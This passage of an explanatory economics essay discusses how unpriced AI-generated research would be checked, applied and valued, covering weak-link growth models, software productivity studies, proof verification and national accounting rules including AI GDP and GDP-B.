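Without such measures, they warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms while less and less of it is what people wanted. In their model, work is wasted when it is both unchecked and misdirected. If AI systems do 100 units of work, people check 30, and a tenth of the rest is misdirected, 7 units are wasted. But the model gives no value to the other 63 units either, though they did what people wanted without anyone checking. That seems too pessimistic, since people use a lot of unchecked work and find the faults while using it.

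The formula also treats time severely, counting an expert's wage for the whole period before the outcome is known, on the grounds that the expert is responsible for any error until then. But a scientist waiting three years for the results of a field trial can do other work in the meantime, and can wait for the results of a hundred other trials during the same period.

A firm will pay to check a bridge design because it plans to build the bridge. In the model, $B$ is close to zero for a theorem that no one intends to buy, unless somebody is curious enough to check it for free, as experts were with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That was a famous question, and few volunteers would check one of thousands of results about an obscure family of algebraic objects. Unpriced research is therefore more likely than other AI work to go unchecked.

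Catalini and colleagues present their argument as a reply to Restrepo, whose model has output eventually growing in proportion to compute. They object that output cannot keep pace with compute if people have to check the work. Restrepo could answer that checking is another kind of bottleneck work, which compute will take over once checking becomes valuable enough. The two sides disagree about whether a machine can do the checking.

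### More code, but few more programs

Software is a good place to test for weak links because programmers record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards.

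AI tools raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes to the code) by as much as 180 percent, but the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50 percent and the number of releases (finished versions for others to use) by 30 percent. The gap between code written and software released was even larger for agents that work alongside a developer, which raised lines of code by 741 percent but releases by only 20 percent.

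Comparing 180 percent with 30 percent slightly exaggerates the effect. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how the most autonomous agents affected releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 percent, which is a fairer comparison with the 30 percent. Releases also differ in size, and counting them misses any improvement in what each one contains.

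Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. In the example of research and use, that would lower the ceiling from 2 to 1.26. The estimate suggests that people and AI are poor substitutes at present, but 1.26 is not a forecast for software because real stages do not have equal weights.

A further loss occurred after release. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share had almost no users. The data cannot show whether the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of books, in which new releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers' time did not grow to match the number of books,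 and engineers' time would not grow to match the number of theorems.

Poor checking can also cause problems that appear only later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects that adopted an AI coding tool sped up for a while but built up more "technical debt", meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder.

Software is only a rough guide to unpriced research. These developers chose what to build, and many wanted users. The drop from the first stage to the last might be even larger for AI systems that pursued their own questions. But the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which can be useful without outside users.

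### Ideas that stay where they are

The evidence from science is less direct. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who examined more than four decades of data on US firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms got at least as many ideas per dollar as before, and that each idea helped the firm that had it about as much as before. Growth was still weak because something else was slowing all firms down.

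This challenges the usual explanation that ideas are getting harder to find. An earlier study, for example, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. If Fort and colleagues are right, adding millions of AI researchers would not fix the main problem.

EIG suggests that ideas may be spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, though it also mentions regulation and slower growth in the labour supply. Slower spreading would fit the weak-link argument, but the study only partly supports that argument, because each new idea helped its own firm no less than before. If use had become the bottleneck inside firms, that benefit should have shrunk. Any bottleneck would therefore be in getting ideas from one firm to another. Unpriced AI research might spread more easily than patented research, because no owner has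 a reason to keep others from using it.

### When a computer can check the work

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of Catalini's argument, describes the time a person needs to check complex work as "fixed by biology". But in mathematics, a person no longer has to do most of the checking. A small, trusted program can verify a proof in Lean, however long it is and whether a person, an AI system or a group of 10,000 agents wrote it. Catalini and colleagues accept that new proofs fall under "easy verification", where checking an answer takes much less effort than understanding it.

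People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they had to check one line, which used definitions that mathematicians had already agreed on. Checking a theory would take much longer if an AI system had invented most of its definitions.

Checking a proof also doesn't find a use for the theorem. We can split $U$ into checking and applying, and give research, checking and applying equal weight with an elasticity of 0.5. If each starts at 1, unlimited research raises the total from 1 to only 1.5, and unlimited research and checking together raise it to 3. The total can grow without limit only if applying the results does too.

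Other fields have partial equivalents of a proof checker. A programmer can run code against a set of tests, but code can pass them all and still contain a security flaw that the tests don't cover. Protein folding, which Catalini and colleagues also count as easy to verify, is a less convincing example because confirming a new prediction of a protein's shape usually takes laboratory work.

### When AI systems check and apply each other's results

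AI systems could also take over the checking that proof programs cannot do. The main objection is that AI systems with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 results are wrong, and an AI checker misses a tenth of the errors, leaving 10 undetected. An equally accurate second checker with independent weaknesses would catch nine of these on average. If it missed exactly the same errors as the first, it would catch none, and people would trust the results more without good reason.

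Catalini and colleagues treat this risk as severe, but its size depends on how the checking works. Two copies of one model reading the same argument are likely to miss the same things. The risk is smaller if the second system comes from a different developer, or if it has to run the code, repeat the calculation or compare the prediction with new measurements. Benjamin Jones expects that better self-checking will be important in allowing AI to take on more research tasks.

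The case for AI systems as users of research is stronger. Jones notes that as knowledge accumulates, each scientist can know only a shrinking share of it. An engineer with a scheduling problem will probably never see the theorem that would solve it, but an AI system that has read both literatures might connect the theorem to the problem. A company could have its agents search millions of free results for any that helped its business, without paying people to read the irrelevant ones.

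A large amount of research with almost no effect can become very productive if AI systems spend a small part of their compute on checking and applying it. In the first example, suppose people supply 1 unit of use and AI systems have 100 units of compute that can do either kind of work as well as people can. If all the compute goes to research, $P$ is 1.98. Moving 5 units to checking and applying raises $P$ to 11, and an even split raises it to about 50.

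AI systems that did research for their own reasons would have no particular motive to make that change, but their owners would. The change would be worth making because, in Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool that helps at a late stage of production raises final output more than an equally powerful tool at an early stage, since fewer bottlenecks come after it. The first coding tools only completed lines of code, while newer agents already prepare whole sets of changes for review.

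### Tests that take time

Some research results cannot be checked by computation alone. A new crop has to grow, a battery has to go through years of use, and a drug has to pass trials in people. Benjamin Jones expects a superintelligence to bring enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where almost all the work is thinking, but possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics. The standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It made one step of drug research vastly faster, but Jones judges that this alone has not sped up drug design very much.

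If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, instant design shortens the project from ten years to eight. The part of a job nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's Law. Jones points out that the law has the same mathematical form as a weak-link model with an elasticity of 0.5.

But good research can also increase the number of successes from scarce tests. If one candidate drug in ten passes its trials, 100 trials yield 10 drugs. If free AI research helped companies choose better candidates and doubled the success rate, the same trials would yield 20. Better choices could at most yield 100 drugs from 100 trials, a tenfold gain, which is far above the gain from faster design. To get close to that limit, AI systems would need to predict how drugs behave in the human body, and they would have to learn much of that from trials.

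Slow fields also hold back the whole economy. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because weak links limit progress within each field and then limit what the fields achieve together. Suppose half of the economy depends on work that AI can do and check with compute alone, and the other half depends on laboratory and field tests. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the halves, a tenfold rise in productivity in the first half and none in the second would raise total productivity by only 82 percent. Most unpriced AI research is in mathematics and computer science, so it would probably benefit the first half.

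## How national accounts record research without a price

Statisticians have to value research in the year it happens, long before anyone has checked most of the results or found a use for them. When the research isn't sold, its recorded value depends heavily on who did it. If a government and a company each spend $10 million proving the same theorem and give it away, the national accounts can show $10 million of output for the government and none for the company.

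In June 2025, the UN Economic and Social Council adopted the latest edition of the international rules, the *System of National Accounts 2025*, but most countries still follow the 2008 edition. The two editions treat research in much the same way and differ mainly in how they add up its costs.

### Who can produce something for nothing

The UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), a collection of draft chapters of the 2025 rules, defines production as an activity that turns labour, capital, goods and services into other goods and services. The activity must be the responsibility of an "institutional unit", which is a household, company, government body or similar entity that can own things and owe money. Fish farming is production, but the growth of wild fish in international waters is not, because nobody manages it.

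An AI system is not an institutional unit today, so its work counts as the work of whoever runs it. If nobody ran it, its research would fall outside the accounts along with the wild fish, however much compute it used. (The forgotten server that proves pointless statements about arithmetic is a different case, since it still has an owner who pays for the electricity.)

Most output is for sale. Some is for the producer's own use, such as a machine tool an engineering firm builds for its own factory. The rest is non-market output, which producers supply free or at prices too low to matter. Under national accounting rules, only governments, central banks and non-profit institutions that serve households can produce non-market output, so a theorem that a company gives away has to count as output for the company's own use or not count at all.

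Statisticians value output that producers keep for their own use at the market price of similar products, or at cost if no such price exists. They also value non-market output at cost. Proofs of famous conjectures have no market, so cost is usually the only figure available, whoever the producer is.

The 2025 rules add a return on capital to the cost of research by governments and non-profits. Suppose a government laboratory produces a proof on its own machines, using $2 million of electricity and $7 million of wear on the chips. The money tied up in the chips could have earned another $1 million elsewhere. The 2008 rules leave out this return for governments and non-profits, so they value the proof at $9 million. If the laboratory had rented the same machines from a cloud company, the rent would have included the company's return on its capital, and the proof would have been recorded at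 $10 million. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts on the recommendations* (2023) removes the difference by including a return to capital in all cases except city parks and historical monuments.

### When a theorem counts as an asset

Since 2008, research has counted as investment if it will benefit its owner. The United Nations' *Chapter 11*, the draft of the 2025 rules on investment, describes intellectual property as knowledge that its developers can sell or use to their own advantage because patents, secrecy or other protections restrict its use by others. The knowledge stops being an asset when the protection ends.

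On a strict reading, a company that publishes a proof therefore has no asset. The same chapter states that research with no economic benefit to its owner is, in principle, intermediate consumption, like electricity or printer paper. Government research qualifies as an asset more easily, because a benefit to public services is enough.

Other passages support counting more research. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE 2008) excludes only research that brings no benefit "discernable at the time of its completion". When statisticians value research at cost, they also include the cost of failed projects, a convention that the Australian Bureau of Statistics quotes from the 2008 rules. They work from totals that companies report in surveys, so they rarely have to decide whether a particular theorem was worth having. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem will probably enter the US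 accounts as part of the company's research investment, although OpenAI gave the result away.

There is a precedent in open-source software. When paid programmers write it for a company, their work usually goes into the accounts as investment, valued at cost, even though anyone can use the program for free. A volunteer's work on the same program does not. (A proof written in Lean is also computer code, so a statistician could file the code under software and the paper about it under research.)

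National accounts record nothing when other people use a free result. The UN chapter counts no transaction when an owner gives copies away, and it leaves out spillovers unless they have a measurable monetary effect on someone. The high social returns that economists estimate for public research appear only later, as higher output from those who used the knowledge.

### The same proof from five producers

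Suppose a producer spends $10 million on a proof, all of it to rent compute from a cloud company in the same country, and then gives the proof away. A year later, someone produces an equally good proof for $1 million.

| Who did the work | What the accounts record | Final output, year 1 | Final output, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Investment, or public services valued at cost | $10 million | $1 million |
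| Non-profit serving households | Investment, or free services valued at cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Company that expects a benefit | Investment valued at cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Company that expects no benefit | Intermediate consumption | 0 | 0 |
| Hobbyist | Household spending on compute | $10 million | $1 million |

The zeros arise because the two companies' value added cancels out. The cloud company adds $10 million, but the company that rented the compute has $10 million of expenses and no output from them, so its value added is minus $10 million. A government that got no benefit from the proof would also treat the cost as intermediate consumption. But the value of its services is the sum of their costs, so the $10 million would be counted as spending on public services.

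The hobbyist's proof is not counted because, by convention, knowledge that households produce for their own use is not part of production. But the hobbyist's purchase of compute is household consumption, so the accounts would show $10 million of final output whether or not the hobbyist proved a theorem.

If the government's proof counts as an asset, it also keeps adding to GDP after the first year. Suppose it loses its value evenly over the following ten years. The $1 million of depreciation each year is a cost of providing public services, so it counts as part of their value. The 2025 rules also include a return on the asset's remaining value. At 5 percent, that return is $500,000 in the first of those years and $2.75 million over all ten. Together with the $10 million recorded in the first year, the proof adds $22.75 million to GDP, whether or not anyone reads it.

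Net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, would rise by only $12.75 million. The United Nations report on the new rules recommends using it alongside GDP, as the conceptually better measure of growth. Its figure is more sensible here, but still doesn't depend on whether the proof was useful.

Research that only AI systems want would be classified in this table by its owner. If a company's agents spent $10 million of its compute on their own algebra, with no benefit to the company, it should record nothing. If a government agency let its agents do the same, GDP would include the $10 million. A charity whose results went only to AI systems would be harder to classify, because the rules have a category for non-profits that serve households but none for those that serve AI systems.

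### When the proof gets cheaper

The figures so far are in current dollars. To find out whether the economy produced more, statisticians divide spending by a price index. In the example, a proof costs 90 percent less in the second year, so an index of the price of proofs would fall from 100 to 10. Dividing the second year's $1 million by 0.1 gives $10 million, so real output would stay the same. This is correct because each year produced one proof of equal quality.

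No one publishes a price index for proofs. If statisticians use an input price index instead, their estimate of real output depends on why the proof became cheaper to produce.

| Reason the cost fell | Chip-hours used | Price per chip-hour | Input price index | Recorded real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Year 1) | 5 million | $2.00 | 100 | $10 million |
| Better algorithms | 500,000 | $2.00 | 100 | $1 million |
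| Cheaper chips | 5 million | $0.20 | 10 | $10 million |
| Some of both | 625,000 | $1.60 | 80 | $1.25 million |

If the cost of producing a proof falls from $10 million to $1 million in a year because chips got cheaper, adjusting a laboratory's spending with an input price index measures its real output correctly. But if the cost falls because algorithms got better, a laboratory that still produces one proof will show a 90 percent fall in real output, even though its actual output hasn't changed. If it instead keeps spending $10 million and produces ten proofs, its recorded output will stay the same, although its actual output has grown tenfold.

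A tenfold fall in a year is plausible. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output at a given level of ability falls about 16-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take about ten months. They also use a finding by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of given performance by about two thirds a year. Those savings would not appear in an index of chip rental prices.

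Statisticians face the same problem with public services. The OECD's *Towards Measuring the Volume Output of Education and Health Services* explains that measuring a service by its inputs misses any change in productivity, and that more and more countries are trying to measure what schools and hospitals provide. Statisticians can count pupils taught or operations performed, and adjust for quality.

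Research is harder to count. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, ask what the unit of measurement for an AI-generated song would be, and whether such a song should have the same value as one by Taylor Swift. The same questions apply to theorems. If statisticians counted each published theorem as one unit, a laboratory could raise its measured output by splitting a long proof into 50 lemmas.

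The error also affects estimates of why the economy grows. If cheap proofs barely add to the recorded stock of research, any later rise in output they cause will look like unexplained productivity growth. Brookings describes the same problem for AI models that companies build for themselves, where unrecorded investment makes an industry look weak at first and surprisingly productive later.

For now, the effect on headline figures would be small. Governments in the United States invested $237.7 billion in research in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government Gross Investment* series. If a tenth of that research became ten times cheaper and governments bought no more of it, recorded investment would fall by about $21 billion, less than a tenth of 1 percent of US GDP. The effect would be much larger in an economy where AI research was a large share of output.

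### The AI economy as an island

Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP instead treats all data centres and AI laboratories as if they were a separate island country that trades with everyone else. The island's GDP is its final output minus its imports. In the earlier tutoring firm example, the AI lab would be the island. It exports $700 of AI output and imports $100 of electricity, so its GDP is $600.

These are their estimates for the United States in 2025.

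| Item | Role in the island's accounts | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research compute | Investment in models | +109.6 |
| AI services | Exports | +164.4 |
| Electricity | Import | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | Import | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | Import | −0.4 |
| **AI GDP** | | **250.7** |

Chips and buildings do not appear, because the island imports them, which lowers its GDP, and installs them as investment, which raises its GDP by the same amount.

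The total is about as large as the revenue of US passenger airlines. Much of it depends on assumptions besides the equal split of compute between research and serving users. Korinek and McKelvey estimate the amount of compute from electricity use and chip rental prices. They then assume that companies sell AI services for 1.5 times the cost of the compute used to provide them, and that the labour for those services costs a tenth as much as the compute. This method automatically includes the free versions of chatbots, because they use compute too.

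AI GDP in current dollars grew by about 145 percent in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that, after adjusting for quality, it grew by about 2,660 percent that year and about 2,600 percent in 2024. The gap in 2025 comes from falling prices, which must have dropped by about 91 percent for output to grow nearly 28-fold while its dollar value grew 2.4-fold.

Most of that fall comes from the price of AI services, which is measured using the cheapest model that reaches a given score on standard tests, or benchmarks. The price per token of these models fell about 35-fold a year. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens to answer the same question, so the price per answer fell 16-fold a year.

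The measured size of AI GDP depends heavily on the base year, which shows how strange these growth rates are. In 2023 prices, AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, slightly more than the output of the US economy. In 2025 prices, the same index implies the same rate of growth, but from about $340 million to $251 billion.

Korinek and McKelvey caution that benchmark scores may not match economic value. For instance, people often use a powerful model for a simple task and gain little from the extra power. The economics blog Conversable Economist similarly objects that the adjustment measures how much better the product is, but buyers may care little about improvements beyond some point. A tutoring firm that gets 16 times as many answers for its money may gain little, because its pupils have no more hours in the day to use them.

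If all the quality improvements had passed into final output, they would have added about 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey treat this as an upper bound. They expect AI output to matter more for GDP once AI systems can replace workers, because people's limited time would no longer restrict how much of that output the economy could use. For unpriced research, when this happens depends partly on whether AI systems can also check and apply the results.

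### Research that never leaves the island

The AI systems on the island might also do research for themselves and never export it. Countries do this kind of thing all the time, and it goes into their GDP as consumption:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + X - M$$

Here $C$ is consumption, $I$ investment, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. Korinek and McKelvey's table has investment, exports and imports but no consumption, because the island has no residents who want anything. When AI systems help develop better AI systems, the work stays on the island too, but it adds to the value of the models.

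A hypothetical island has 100 units of compute, measured by cost. It uses half for training and half for services, which it exports for 75. Its imports are 10, so its GDP is 115. If the AI systems move 20 units from services to classifying algebraic objects for their own satisfaction, exports fall to 45.

| Treatment of the algebra | $C$ | $I$ | $X$ | $M$ | Island GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 0 | 50 | 45 | 10 | 85 |
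| Consumption by AI systems, valued at cost | 20 | 50 | 45 | 10 | 105 |
| Investment, because it improves the models | 0 | 70 | 45 | 10 | 105 |
| Korinek and McKelvey's estimating method | 0 | 50 | 75 | 10 | 115 |

Their method gives 115 because it starts from total compute and assumes how it is split. It would still give 115 if the island had stopped exporting. But in every row, people get only 45 worth of services from the island instead of 75.

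Better sales data would fix the last row, but no data would settle whether the answer should be 85 or 105. A statistician can record the 20 as consumption only if an AI system can be a final user, which Korinek's earlier model of machine agents allows but the international rules do not. Recording it as investment avoids this problem but requires evidence that the algebra improved the models.

Measuring the real growth of this research would be harder still. If the island spent the same 20 on algebra a year later, the adjustment for training would make the output about 3 times as large, and the adjustment for services 16 times as large. Neither adjustment was designed to measure this kind of research. There are no outside buyers whose payments could be used to judge which is closer, and there is no benchmark for algebra that only AI systems care about.

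### Asking people what a result is worth

Economists have other methods for valuing free things, which they have mostly applied to websites and apps, where the problem is already large. Coyle and Poquiz report that in 2025 OpenAI had about 400 million weekly users and 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service, so fewer than one user in 25 was paying for it. The solutions they list include counting the cost of providing the free service as consumption, using the price of the paid version, and asking people to choose between the service and a sum of money.

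The price of a comparable paid product is little help in valuing a proof. One could instead estimate what human mathematicians would have charged for it. If five of them would have needed four years at $150,000 a year each, this method values the proof at $3 million, whatever the AI system cost to run. But the method assumes that somebody would have hired them, so it would assign the same value to a proof that nobody would have paid for.

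Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues developed GDP-B, a measure that Korinek and McKelvey cite. The B stands for benefits, meaning what users gain from a good beyond what they pay for it. To measure these benefits, researchers ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free service for a month, and sometimes carry out the exchange so that people have a reason to answer honestly. GDP-B adds the growth in these benefits to the growth of GDP.

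Suppose 20,000 mathematicians and students use the free proof, and each would want an average of $60 to go without it for a year. The annual benefit is then $1.2 million. This method has a large advantage over valuing research at its cost, because the benefit would be the same whether the proof cost $10 million or $1 million to produce, and whether a government or a company paid for it.

However, this method only works for things people know they use. If a bus company used the theorem to plan its timetable, passengers would value the shorter wait but couldn't put a value on the theorem, because they wouldn't know it was involved. Asking the mathematicians instead would miss the benefit to passengers. Statisticians would have to value the bus service and then work out how much of the improvement came from mathematics.

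People may also value basic science that they never use. For example, someone who will never read a physics paper may still be glad that physicists found the Higgs boson. To estimate this value, economists ask taxpayers what they would pay for research even if they got nothing practical from it. Massimo Florio and Francesco Giffoni surveyed French taxpayers about future particle accelerators at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. On average, people said they would pay more than the few euros a year they already contributed through taxes.

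In an earlier cost-benefit analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, Florio and colleagues used a survey of university students to estimate the value of discovery for its own sake. They counted training for young scientists, new technology at supplier firms and visits by tourists separately. They gave no value to future inventions based on the discoveries, because nobody could predict them. Separating the value of discovery itself from its practical benefits is sensible and would suit AI research well.

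If 40 million taxpayers would each pay 5 euros a year, the total is 200 million euros. But people often overstate what they would pay, since they don't have to hand over the money, and their answers tend to change little with the size of what is on offer. A person who would pay 5 euros for one great theorem might pay 6 for a thousand. Multiplying 5 euros by the number of theorems AI systems can prove would soon exceed everyone's income.

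CERN also explains its discoveries to the public. It is hard to be glad about a result that no one has heard of or could understand. People might even pay to stop AI systems from doing such research and free the electricity for other uses, in which case the survey would show a negative value for the research.

### Counting welfare instead of output

All these surveys take people's wants as given. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that this becomes a mistake once AI systems can influence what people want. If a company released AI-generated proofs along with a chatbot that persuaded everyone they were beautiful, the surveys would record a large benefit.

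Ruan proposes valuing things by how much they contribute to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without them. The measure covers health, relationships, meaning and control over one's own life, and accounts for who gains and for environmental limits. Gains in one area cannot make up for a loss that pushes another below a critical threshold. For example, if a data centre used so much power that a hospital had to close wards, the theorems it produced could not offset that harm, however many there were.

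This standard is demanding, and Ruan deliberately gives no equation for it. Two people who agreed on every principle could still disagree about whether the 3-SAT algorithm had contributed more to human life than a new swimming pool. The framework still uses prices and GDP as partial evidence. It seems more useful for deciding which research deserves public money than for producing a quarterly figure.

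The methods also differ in whose judgement they rely on.

| Method | Source of the value | Research that only AI systems want |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation at cost | What the producer spent | Included if a government pays, left out if a company gets no benefit |
| AI GDP | Prices of compute and AI services | Included automatically, as if it were training or sales |
| GDP-B | Users of free goods | Zero, because no person uses it |
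| Surveys about basic science | The public, including people who never use the results | Whatever people would pay for it to exist, which could be negative |
| Ruan's approach | Effects on people and the planet | No value in itself, but harm to people counts against it |

Ruan's answer in the last row could change, because although the theory does not assume that AI systems have welfare, Ruan accepts that the accounts would need revision if credible evidence of sentience appeared. Someone could also extend GDP-B by asking an AI system how much compute it would accept to give up algebra.

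That would raise a problem that surveys of people don't have, because AI systems can be copied. If one system would accept $60 of compute a year to do without a theorem, 10,000 copies of it would accept $600,000. The operator could double the recorded benefit by starting another 10,000 copies, without proving anything new. A statistician would first have to decide whether the copies count as one user or many.

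A more modest step would be a satellite account, a supplementary set of tables that leaves GDP unchanged. The 2025 rules already encourage countries to compile such tables for unpaid housework, which GDP leaves out. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that their estimates could help build one for AI. Such an account could list the compute used for unsold research, who did the work, and whether any person or company later used the results, without putting a single price on all of this. AI companies would have to supply the data, and they currently do not even publish how they divide their compute between research and serving customers.
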